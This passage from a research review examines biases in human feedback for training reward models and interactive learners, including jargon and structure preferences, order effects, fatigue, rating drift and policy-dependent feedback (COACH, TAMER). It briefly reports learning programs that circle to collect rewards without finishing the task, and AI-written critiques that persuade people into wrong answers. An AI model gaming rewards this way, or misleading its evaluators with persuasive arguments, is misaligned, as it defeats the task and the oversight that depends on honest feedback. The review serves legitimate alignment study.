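Controlled comparisons suggest that people who like confident and well-organised answers do not necessarily like technical language, so complexity bias may not be a single tendency. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers took the majority's choice.

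People chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, that version replaced a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure with one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time. But they strongly preferred structured answers, such as those with lists, and chose them about as often as reward models did (89.5% of pairs).

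The results were different in a sample of the data used to train those reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one had a list format, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Jargon in ordinary answers may come with useful detail, whereas the rewritten answers added jargon without the detail. The people in the experiment also had to explain their choices in writing, which may have made them more careful.

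The reward models chose the jargon version 47.5% of the time, so they did not favour jargon overall, but they failed to learn how much people disliked it when it added nothing. Bharadwaj and colleagues then gave the models extra training on examples in which the rejected answer had added jargon, length or vagueness. After this training, the models chose the jargon version just over 23% of the time.

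People also sometimes ask for simpler text. In a small study in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), 13 of 16 people liked being able to adjust the complexity of an answer. All 16 wanted less jargon as they lowered the setting, and most also wanted less information and shorter answers. Under the rater instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, complexity should usually have no direct effect on a preference, but raters should mark an answer down for clarity if it is much more technical than necessary.

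The term "complexity bias" therefore seems to cover several tendencies. Assertiveness makes factual errors harder to notice, while a list may appeal to people simply because it is easy to read. Long words did not hide factual errors in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, and people rejected unnecessary jargon in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment. Penalising all of these features together could make the reward model worse at predicting what people want. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models to favour structured answers less, the models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, although this increase could be due to chance.

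### Expertise, time and tools

Raters miss factual errors even when they can use a search engine. Hosking and colleagues told their crowd raters to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, yet the raters marked far fewer errors than the researchers did. The raters earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took them less than three minutes. The researchers may have found more errors because they knew more, took longer or cared more about the result. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with better incentives, but did not test this.

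In Wen and colleagues' experiment, programmers with relevant experience, ten minutes and a bonus for being right still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. The researchers did not compare more and less skilled people or vary the time limit, so the experiment can't show how much extra skill or time would help.

More careful labels also help only if the reward model can use the information the labelers relied on. In the reading experiment, the task-specific reward model learned from labels by people who had no time limit, but acceptance of wrong answers still rose by about 24 points, as it did with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. The reward models couldn't check whether an argument was true because they didn't have the passage.

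AI tools can help raters find mistakes. In an experiment described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), people who used AI-written critiques caught more bugs in code than people who worked alone. But a critique can be both wrong and persuasive. In an example from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), three people working alone correctly answered "no" to a question about a trade. Three others, who saw AI-written arguments for both answers, all wrongly said "yes". The argument for "yes" was that someone had tried to hide the real basis for the trade. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

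Raters tend to mark down expressions of doubt, but these can also help people spot errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a study of 210 people who judged whether an AI system had placed the right piece in a puzzle. Detailed messages that expressed doubt made people less likely to think the system was right. But with these messages, people rated correct placements an average of 27.7 points higher than wrong ones, while with generic messages there was no difference. In a smaller test where the system expressed doubt according to its own measured uncertainty, the difference was only 8.8 points, so the benefit depends on how well a model can tell when it might be wrong.

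## Order effects, fatigue and drift in labelling

A rater with enough skill, time and tools to judge an answer well may still judge it differently at another moment. Metz and colleagues call this temporal bias, which includes favouring the answer that comes first, judging an answer by comparison with the previous one, tiring during a session, and becoming stricter over weeks or months.

Metz and colleagues cite only two works in support of temporal bias, and neither measures order effects, fatigue or drift in people's ratings. One is Saito and colleagues' study of AI judges that favour longer text, and the other is about people who push a robot's arms to correct its movements. Better evidence comes from other work, much of which is also about AI judges.

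### Position within a pair

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B by 1 in log-odds, and whichever answer comes first gets a bonus of 1. A then wins 88% of the time when it comes first (log-odds of 2) and 50% of the time when it comes second (log-odds of 0). If the developer uses each order equally often, A wins 69% of all comparisons, and a reward model that ignores order learns a difference of about 0.80 instead of 1.

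When the order is random, a bonus for coming first shrinks the learned difference between two responses but can't reverse their ranking. If A is better, it wins more often when it comes first than B does when B comes first, so A wins more than half of all comparisons however large the bonus is. With a bonus of 2, the learned difference falls to 0.45.

A fixed order is more dangerous. If A always came first, the reward model would learn a difference of 2, and if A always came second, it would learn that the answers were equally good. If the bonus were 1.5 and A always came second, the reward model would rank A below B by 0.5. The order could be fixed in this way if a labelling tool always put the current model's answer on the left and the new model's on the right.

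A developer who varies the order and records it can also recover the full margin by adding the bonus b to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds(first beats second) = r(first) − r(second) + b

In the example, A's log-odds are 2 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. Half the sum of these numbers is the true difference of 1, and half the gap between them is the bonus of 1 for coming first. This works if the bonus is the same for every pair. *DIAL* (2026), which describes a method for removing order effects from AI judges, cites several versions of the Bradley-Terry model that include a term for this bonus.

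Position seems to have only a small effect on people's rankings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four language models side by side, in random positions, and then rank them. Models in the first, second, third and fourth positions were ranked top 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6% of the time. Only the last position had a significant advantage, with odds 1.19 times those of the first, or about 0.17 in log-odds. In pairwise comparisons, a bonus of that size would reduce a learned reward difference from 1 to just 0.99.

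When GPT-4o role-played the same participants and held its own conversations with the models, it had a much larger bias in the opposite direction. It ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the model in the last position best 7.2% of the time.

Several other measurements of order effects cover only AI judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of the judges it tested favoured the first answer. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges chose between two summaries. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent.

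These figures are a poor guide to human bias. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares people and models on a task that involved evaluating a man and a woman in either order. The order had no significant effect on about 600 people from an earlier study, but large effects on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

*FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, tested AI judges for position bias but not its human annotators, because people might remember a pair when they saw it again in reverse order. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing each order to different people, or by randomising positions across many comparisons, as Kirk and colleagues did.

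### Carry-over from the previous item

An earlier item can affect a later judgment through contrast or assimilation. When an average answer follows an excellent one, contrast makes it seem worse, while assimilation makes it seem better because the rater's second judgment stays close to the first.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, review the psychology behind such effects. When people judge something on its own, they tend to compare it with similar things they recently saw. According to Helson's adaptation-level theory (1964), they judge it against a reference level that pools their past experience. If this is right, a long series of good answers should raise a rater's reference level, but a single good answer should barely change it.

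Carry-over does the most harm when the order of items is systematic. Suppose a rater always scores model C's answers straight after a weak model's, and model D's straight after a strong model's. Contrast with the preceding answers would favour C. If the order is random, both models follow weak and strong answers equally often on average, so carry-over adds noise without favouring either. Side-by-side comparison also cancels any effect that the previous pair has equally on both answers.

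Chen and colleagues tested for contrast in votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors can choose one of two answers, call a tie or say both are bad. A "both are bad" vote is an absolute judgment, so contrast could affect it. The website chooses which models each visitor sees. Visitors who had just seen stronger models did not judge the next pair more harshly.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so successive comparisons can cover very different topics. A paid rater who scores dozens of answers to similar prompts may be more prone to contrast effects. In the small experiment with cute and plain robot faces, people gave a higher overall rating to whichever robot they saw first, so order can matter when people rate a few similar things in turn.

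### Corrections that make sense only together

Successive pieces of feedback can also depend on each other for good reasons. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries to the wrong part of a table. A person wants to redirect the bag without squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm in the right direction but deforms the bag, and the second moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape.

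A robot that interprets each push separately will take the first one as evidence that the person doesn't care about the bag. Li and colleagues' method instead scores all the pushes together. For each objective θ that the person might have, it calculates

D(θ) = Σ wᴷ⁻ᵗ × R(path after push t, θ) − c × Σ (force of push t)²

where K is the number of pushes, R is the reward that the objective gives to a path, w sets how much earlier paths count, and c is the cost of effort. The method then compares D(θ) with D*(θ), the highest score that any sequence of K pushes could have reached under the same objective. The likelihood of the observed pushes is roughly exp(D(θ) − D*(θ)), so an objective becomes more probable if the person could hardly have done better by it.

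For example, suppose the first push is 2 points short of the best possible push if the person cares about the bag, and is the best possible push if they don't. Taken alone, it suggests that they don't care, by a factor of e², or about 7 to 1. Now suppose the two pushes together are the best possible if the person cares about the bag, but 1 point short if they don't, because they would not have bothered to restore its shape. Taken together, the pushes suggest that the person does care, by a factor of e, or about 2.7 to 1.

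Li and colleagues tested the method with nine people, who each corrected the real robot arms in five rounds. The researchers told them which of three objectives to pursue. The method identified the assigned objective 82.2% of the time. A version that treated the pushes as independent was right 31.1% of the time, no better than guessing, and one that used only the final path was right 53.3% of the time.

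In a simulated navigation task with 15 people, using only the final path worked about as well as the full method with one robot, but much worse with two. People could easily correct one robot almost completely, so its final path showed what they wanted. With two robots, even the best corrections left faults in the final path.

These were small tests with few possible objectives, and the feedback consisted of physical corrections, not ratings. People corrected the robots sensibly, so the dependence between their pushes was not a bias. The errors came from a learning method that wrongly assumed the pushes were independent.

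### Fatigue

Tired raters may choose at random or take shortcuts. Random choices only shrink the learned difference between two answers, but shortcuts can reverse it. Suppose that rested raters choose the better of two answers 73% of the time, and that tired raters always choose the longer one, which is worse. Once tired raters supply more than about 32% of the labels, the longer answer wins most comparisons. A tired rater who always clicks on the left does less harm if the answers appear in random order, because those clicks are then random choices.

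*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looks for fatigue in three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. On average, they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row at first, and 1.7 to 1.9 times by the sixth and seventh batches. The increase was clear in two of the annotators, and agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the same late batches.

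The longer runs of the same label could mean that annotators had started repeating labels without thinking, or that one label had become more common. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels long. If one label accounts for 60% of the texts and the others for 20% each, the average run is 1.8. The drop in agreement makes fatigue more likely, though harder texts could also have lowered agreement. The annotators were labelling sentiment, so the result may not apply to people choosing between a model's answers.

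Developers can protect comparisons between models by shuffling the items, so that no model's answers come mostly at the end of a session. But if tired raters choose longer answers, shuffling does not stop the reward model from learning to favour length.

### Asking the same people again

The most direct way to find out whether judgments change is to repeat the question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this by asking people to judge pairs of hypothetical patients who both needed the only available kidney. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled to keep people from recognising the repeats.

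On average, people went against their own usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Two answers from the same person to the same pair differ more often than that. If someone departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of their answers will differ 32% of the time.

Reversals like these may be only noise. To look for lasting changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

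Many of the more consistent people came to base their choices on fewer of the patients' details. They may have been saving effort because they were tired, or they may have worked out which details mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from the others, but Keswani and colleagues point out that the two can't be told apart from the choices alone. People who took longer over a pair tended to be slightly less consistent on it, so carelessness doesn't explain all the reversals.

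Inconsistent people were also harder to predict. Models trained separately for each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people whose answers and fitted models were both stable. For a single language model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict a choice that a person makes differently each time.

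The participants were members of the public judging invented cases, so doctors might be more consistent. The sample may also have been unusually conscientious, because only about a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed enough sessions.

People's broad preferences about AI behaviour seem to last longer than their answers to hard questions. Kirk and colleagues recruited their 530 participants from people who had written descriptions of how they wanted an AI system to behave two years earlier. When participants saw their descriptions again, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This result doesn't contradict Keswani and colleagues', because agreeing with an earlier statement is easier than making the same choice again without seeing the first one.

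Kirk and colleagues asked people for both ratings and a ranking in the same trial, and the two methods agreed on the best model only 68.8% of the time. Some inconsistency therefore appears within minutes if the form of the question changes. The study did not ask people to judge the same conversations again later. Individual habits can persist despite this inconsistency, and Chen and colleagues, in their study of stated priorities, found stable differences between people in how much they favoured longer answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that some ratings may not reflect any settled preference, since people can form a judgment on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

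### Standards that rise over months

Chen, Zheng and Zhu used Chatbot Arena to test whether people judge unchanged models more harshly over time. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models with fixed versions. Voters did not know which models they were judging.

The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all 14 pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

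In the researchers' model, a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below a threshold. If the threshold rises, voters reject more pairs, but which answer is better doesn't change. This fits the votes from 2024, when rejections rose by 1.91 points a month while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

The rise also appeared among returning voters, at 1.90 points a month, so a change in who was voting can't explain all of it. The later newcomers arrived, the stricter they were from their first recorded vote. The researchers identified voters by a code derived from their network address, so some "voters" may have been several people sharing a connection.

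Voters might also have begun to ask harder questions, but the rise remained when the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and it appeared even on easy English ones. The public data don't include the prompts themselves, though, so the researchers could not rule out changes that these measures missed. They also counted voters as pickier whether those voters demanded more or noticed more mistakes.

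The researchers estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Better models elsewhere may have raised people's expectations, as adaptation-level theory predicts. But standards don't always rise. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching improvement in the work.

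Drift of this kind would mislead a developer who pooled absolute labels from different periods. Suppose raters rejected an old model's answers 15.5% of the time in 2023 and a new model's answers 20% of the time in 2024. The new model would look worse, even if the same raters would have rejected the old model's answers 23.3% of the time in 2024. Collecting ratings for both models in the same month avoids the problem.

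Chen and colleagues recommend that developers who need absolute labels have people keep judging some pairs of unchanged models. To test this, they used the other models' pairs to estimate each month's drift, then subtracted it from each model's results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The method corrects for a change in standards that applies to all models, but not for a trainer who raises the standard for one learner as it improves.

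### The rater state hypothesis

Standards could also shift because of the stress that raters may share when they work under the same poor conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress may change what these raters prefer, and in the same direction. They use "rater state" for a rater's mood, attention and ability to regulate emotion while labelling. If the reward a rater sees in an answer depends on their state s, the labels reflect an average over states:

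P(A beats B) = average over s of 1 / (1 + exp(r(B, s) − r(A, s)))

The usual Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the labeller's state makes no difference. Different states add only noise if their effects balance out, but they bias the labels if stressed states are common and push choices in one direction.

Checks on agreement between raters may miss such a change. Suppose rested raters prefer answer A to answer B by 1 in log-odds, and stressed raters prefer B by the same amount. Two raters in the same state, whether rested or stressed, will agree on 61% of comparisons. A manager who compared raters working the same shift would therefore see no difference in agreement, even though the preferred answer had changed. If stressed raters supplied a quarter of the labels, A's overall win rate would fall from 73% to 62%, and its learned lead would fall from 1 to 0.47 in log-odds.

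Raters might bring stress from other work, such as reviewing violent content, or develop it while comparing answers about abuse or self-harm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that stressed raters will increasingly prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. They expect this shift in preference to be much larger for answers to people in distress than for answers to neutral questions. A stable pattern of labels over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

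The paper proposes an audit but does not measure the effect. The evidence of strain it cites comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare answers. The audit can look for the predicted style in publicly available models, but a developer could also have chosen that style deliberately. To test whether raters' preferences change with exposure, researchers would need records of what each rater saw and when, which are usually not public.

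## Feedback that changes as the learner improves

Trainers often raise the standard for a learner as it improves. A piano teacher might praise a beginner for playing a scale without stopping, ignore the same scale a month later and criticise it after a year. Feedback like this is policy-dependent, because it depends on how an action compares with what the learner usually does. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) contrasts it with policy-independent feedback, which depends only on how good the action is. TAMER assumes that feedback is policy-independent.

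### The advantage of an action

The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the learner's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward if the learner takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected total if it follows that policy from s onward.

Suppose a dog can walk home through a flower bed (worth 1), by a detour around it (worth 3) or by the shortest permitted path (worth 5). A trainer whose feedback equals the advantage would respond as follows.

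| Dog's usual route | Feedback for flower bed | Feedback for detour | Feedback for shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower bed | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| Detour | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Shortest path | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The shortest path always has a value of 5, but the dog gets feedback of +2 for taking it when its average is 3, and 0 once its average reaches 5. A model that treats this feedback as a fixed reward learns that the path has become worse.

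This mistake can undo the training. Suppose a dog that usually crosses the flower bed tries the other two routes once each, earning +2 for the detour and +4 for the shortest path. It adopts the shortest path and earns 0 on each of the next two trips. The average label for the shortest path is then 1.33, below the detour's 2, so a program that follows the averages sends the dog back to the detour. A trainer who is still watching will give the detour −2, which lowers its average to 0 and restores the shortest path. If the trainer has left, the dog keeps taking the detour.

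### The same step after different behaviour

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge the same step differently depending on the learner's skill. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing green cells. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight across the green cells, alright dogs took a detour and good dogs took the shortest permitted path.

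Each dog made three trips. It followed its assigned behaviour on the first two and took the detour on the third, whatever feedback it had received. After every move, people set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, which the researchers scored as −50, to treats, which they scored as 50. The table shows the feedback for the first step of the third trip.

| Behaviour on the first two trips | Mean feedback | Median feedback | Sign of the advantage |
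|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that tiredness could explain that. Tiredness doesn't explain well why people would switch from reward to punishment.

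The results fit the advantage only roughly. A dog that took the detour on all three trips was doing as well as usual, so its advantage was zero, yet people punished it, perhaps for failing to learn. The experiment also can't distinguish a deliberate judgment of progress from a simple contrast effect, in which the detour looks better to someone who has just watched two walks across the green cells.

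### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues designed a learning method for such feedback, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It adapts a common kind of reinforcement learning program that has two parts. The actor is the policy. The critic predicts future reward and calculates, after each action, how much better or worse the result was than predicted. On average this difference equals the advantage, and the program uses it to adjust the actor. COACH has no critic and uses the trainer's feedback instead:

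change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, f is the feedback, α sets the size of each adjustment, and π(s, a) is the probability of the action. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often than rare ones.

Praise therefore makes an action more likely, and punishment makes it less likely. Feedback of 0 changes nothing, so the dog that gets 0 for the shortest path keeps taking it.

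Under this rule, one form of generosity also has no effect on the average adjustment. If a trainer adds the same bonus c to the feedback for every action in a situation, the average adjustment changes by α × c × Σ ∇π(s, a), which is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. This holds only if the trainer is equally generous to every action and each reward counts only for the action that earned it.

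If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH improves the policy until no small change would improve it further. But a trainer can't see the policy, and has to estimate how the learner usually behaves by watching it.

### Teaching a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues then tried COACH on a small wheeled robot that had a camera and chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a games controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball and backing away from it when it was close, each in under two minutes.

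With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. It tended to forget earlier lessons. In one demonstration, the trainer used many quick presses of the reward button to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and also taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this with a single press, it moved forward. TAMER had treated the single press as a new estimate of the value of staying still, which was now lower than the estimated value of moving forward. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still.

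The trainer was one of the researchers and chose techniques that suit COACH, such as reducing praise for behaviour the robot had learned. The test shows that COACH can learn quickly from a skilled trainer, but it doesn't show how well the method works with ordinary users.

### When the trainer uses another scheme

A learner can't know in advance what kind of feedback a trainer will give. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined three kinds: the immediate reward for each step, a score of 1 for a correct action and 0 for any other, and the advantage.

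The original COACH ignores the discount factor. For example, suppose going left earns 4 and then 10 a step later, while going right earns 10 at once. With a discount factor of 0.5, going left is worth 9 and going right is worth 10, but COACH would still learn to go left. E-COACH, a revised version, corrects this by multiplying the adjustment at step t by γ^t. It is proven to converge under all three kinds of feedback, although it may settle on a policy that is not the best one.

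The proof for correct-or-incorrect feedback assumes that the trainer keeps giving 1 for correct actions forever. If the task ends at the goal, positive circuits can return. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot beside its goal earns 1 by entering. If it steps away, steps back and then enters, it can earn 0, 1 and 1, which is worth 1.71 after discounting. Feedback that equals the advantage doesn't have this problem, because a learner's actions are on average as good as its usual behaviour. The expected total of its future feedback is therefore zero, so it gains nothing by delaying the end of the task.

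Shah and colleagues also compared E-COACH with TAMER and Q-learning in a simulated grid of 100 squares. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did poorly with immediate rewards, because it considers only the next response and is designed for feedback that already accounts for the future. It also had difficulty with advantage feedback, though this result is less certain because Shah and colleagues cite other experiments in which TAMER handled such feedback well. In principle, TAMER should handle it if it can keep up as the labels change, since the action with the highest advantage is always the best next action. No people took part, so the comparison shows how each program responds to perfectly consistent feedback.

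### Late feedback

Live feedback also arrives late, usually 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event the person means to judge. A robot that acts every 33 milliseconds takes 6 to 24 more actions in that time. If the robot credits each reward to its latest action, a trainer who praises it for turning towards a ball may reinforce whatever it did after the turn. Feedback always comes after the event, so collecting more of it won't average out the error.

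In the robot experiment, TAMER spread each reward evenly over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, so about 18 actions shared it. COACH instead looked back six actions, or about 0.2 seconds, and gave the most credit to the action it found there and less to earlier ones. It did this with a running total called an eligibility trace:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

COACH multiplies the feedback by the eligibility trace e, which includes terms for earlier actions, instead of by the latest term alone. The number λ sets how fast credit for older actions fades. For feedback of +1 or −1, λ was 0.95, so an action's credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action taken two minutes earlier still got about 70% as much credit as the latest one.

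The trainer used the longer trace for a technique borrowed from animal training. After teaching the robot to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder and then gave feedback of +4, which reinforced the whole route. The robot could then go to the cylinder without the ball. A long trace is less useful when a trainer wants to praise one action, because it also reinforces any mistakes along the way.

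### Feedback on what comes next

Some feedback comes before the action it concerns, like the hints that Sophie's trainers gave about objects it had not yet picked up. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a version of TAMER that can use such feedback. While the robot carries out one action, it announces the next, for example by saying "left". The trainer has two buttons for judging the current action and two for judging the next one.

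The program pairs feedback on the plan with the announced action and the situation in which the robot expects to take it, then adds this example to the same training data as ordinary feedback. A trainer can therefore teach the robot to avoid a dangerous action without letting it take that action. This also saves time, because the robot doesn't have to return to where it was after a wrong move. The paper describes a prototype and leaves the comparison with ordinary TAMER to later experiments.

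### Praise that fades

Trainers may also stop praising a learner once it has mastered a task. Cederborg and colleagues report this from an earlier study of a software agent that learned from visitors to an online chat room. Over five months, the agent's average reward fell, even from two of its most devoted trainers, although it had learned to do what they liked. A developer who judged the agent by its average reward would have concluded that it was getting worse. Boredom may have caused some of the decline, because the visitors valued novelty.

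In Sophie's Kitchen, by contrast, people gave rewards more often as training went on, because they saw their feedback was working. Whether praise fades may therefore depend on how long training lasts and whether the trainer thinks the learner still needs help.

Ho and colleagues measured the decline in a longer version of their dog-training experiment, in which 41 people had to respond to every move. The dog improved over four simulated days and then walked the path perfectly for the next seven. Rewards for correct steps other than the final one fell by about 0.05 a day on a scale from −1 to 1. On the twelfth day, when the dog walked the loop through the garden, these steps still earned about 0.43. Feedback that equalled the advantage would have fallen to zero for steps the dog always got right.

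By then the total reward for the loop averaged 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Fading praise can therefore weaken a loop of positive reward, though Ho and colleagues note that other loops may still have had a positive total reward.

People were also good at judging the dog's ability. Their daily ratings of its ability correlated with its true ability at 0.93 on average, while their ratings of its improvement correlated with its true improvement at 0.49. This supports the idea that trainers can estimate a learner's usual behaviour, at least in a simple task.

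### Feedback as communication

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that people use reward and punishment to communicate which actions are right. In their example, a mentor praises a student's short, clear sentences, and the student keeps writing them after graduating, when the mentor no longer reads the work. The student has taken the praise as information about good writing. A learner who treated praise only as a reward should lose interest in the action when the praise stops.

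In a later article, Ho and colleagues tested this account against the idea that people try to set up rewards for the learner to maximise. They first checked whether positive circuits depended on the kind of feedback. They gave 40 people a purely physical scale, from a shock to a biscuit, and another 40 a purely verbal one, from harsh scolding to strong praise. At least one positive circuit appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

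They then had people train learners that responded to their feedback. Three experiments, each with 180 people, used the same six learning programs. Four programs tried to maximise the trainer's rewards. The other two treated each response as evidence of what the trainer wanted, using Bayes' rule:

P(target | feedback) ∝ P(target) × Π P(response | action, target)

Suppose such a learner expects praise for 90% of right actions and 10% of wrong ones. Each time it is praised for entering the house, its odds that entering is right rise by a factor of 9. The praise makes the learner more certain, but gives it no reason to leave the house and come back for more.

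People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but had much more success teaching the whole task to the two that treated feedback as evidence. The others often walked around collecting rewards without going in. This was also true when the learner was a simulated four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. Programs that were better at maximising reward generally learned the task less well.

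In simulations, all the reward-maximising programs learned the task when the trainer gave a large reward for reaching the goal, punished wrong moves and gave nothing for correct steps along the way. Human trainers did not move towards this strategy. They reduced their rewards for correct steps no more for the reward-maximising programs than for the others.

This seems to conflict with Knox and Stone's finding that most people who trained far-sighted robots punished more than they rewarded. But Ho and colleagues' comparison covered only the rewards for correct steps, so it would not have shown whether people also punished wrong steps more. The training also lasted only ten short simulated days, so people had little time to work out why a dog kept turning back.

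The communication account and the advantage account overlap, and Ho and Littman worked on both. In the advantage account, praise means that an action was better than usual, whereas in the simplest form of the communication account it means that the action was right. The dog that improved from the green cells to the detour earned praise even though its route was still wrong, which fits the advantage account. The dog that walked perfectly for a week still earned praise, which fits the communication account better.

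A learner that takes praise to mean "right" can also draw the wrong conclusion. If the trainer praises the detour three times because it is better than the flower bed, the learner's estimate of the odds that the trainer wants the detour rises by a factor of 729. The trainer would then have to scold the learner several times to reverse that conclusion.

### Biased feedback or a misread message?

Metz and colleagues' definition of temporal bias covers feedback that depends on the stage of the interaction. A trainer who gives the same action +2 and later 0 has made an error if the labels are on a fixed scale, but both labels are exactly right if they state the action's advantage. In the dog experiments, the researchers asked people to train a dog using treats and shocks, not to rate how good each route was. It therefore seems fairer to attribute the error to the program that averages the labels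 than to the people who gave them.

In this case, adding back the learner's average recovers the original values, giving 2 + 3 = 5 for the first label and 0 + 5 = 5 for the second. This requires a record of how well the learner was doing when it received each label.

Some feedback still misstates the advantage. People punished the dog that was doing as well as usual, although its advantage was zero, and a trainer may misjudge what a learner usually does. The learner also can't tell whether a trainer who gives a 0 is tired or satisfied.

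### Comparisons over successive rounds

Developers of language models often collect comparisons in rounds, with a better model each time. If raters judge both answers in a pair against the model's usual quality, that baseline cancels out of the comparison, just as a rater's generosity does. Answers worth 5 and 4 differ in advantage by 1 whether the model averages 3 or 5.

Raters may also use a standard that doesn't move. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people compare two clips of behaviour by their regret, which is how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour:

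P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(1) − regret(2)))

The best possible behaviour stays the same as the learner improves, so these preferences should not shift between rounds. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a program treats such choices as reflecting the total reward in each clip. The program learns to approximate each action's advantage over the best policy and uses that as a reward. If the approximation were exact, this reward would be zero for the best actions and negative for all others, so no loop could have a positive total.

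Comparisons could still shift if raters changed what they looked for. A rater trying to teach might choose the more readable answer while the model writes badly, and the more accurate one once it writes well. Pooling comparisons from both stages would then mix two different criteria. Ho and colleagues suggest that some dog trainers may have taught in similar stages, first training the dog to stay on the path and only later to go to the house.

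The experiments with dogs can't show whether this happens with language models, because people rated single moves instead of comparing answers. The Chatbot Arena votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed can't show it either, because the models never changed and the voters were not trying to teach them. A direct test would give the same pairs of answers to two groups of raters, one that had worked with an early version of a model and one that had worked with a later version.

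## Telling a bias from a preference, and correcting it

A rater who keeps choosing the longer of two answers may value the extra detail, or may take length as a sign of care without reading closely. The labels can look the same in both cases, but the developer should keep what the reward model learns from the preference for detail and remove what it learns from the bias toward length.

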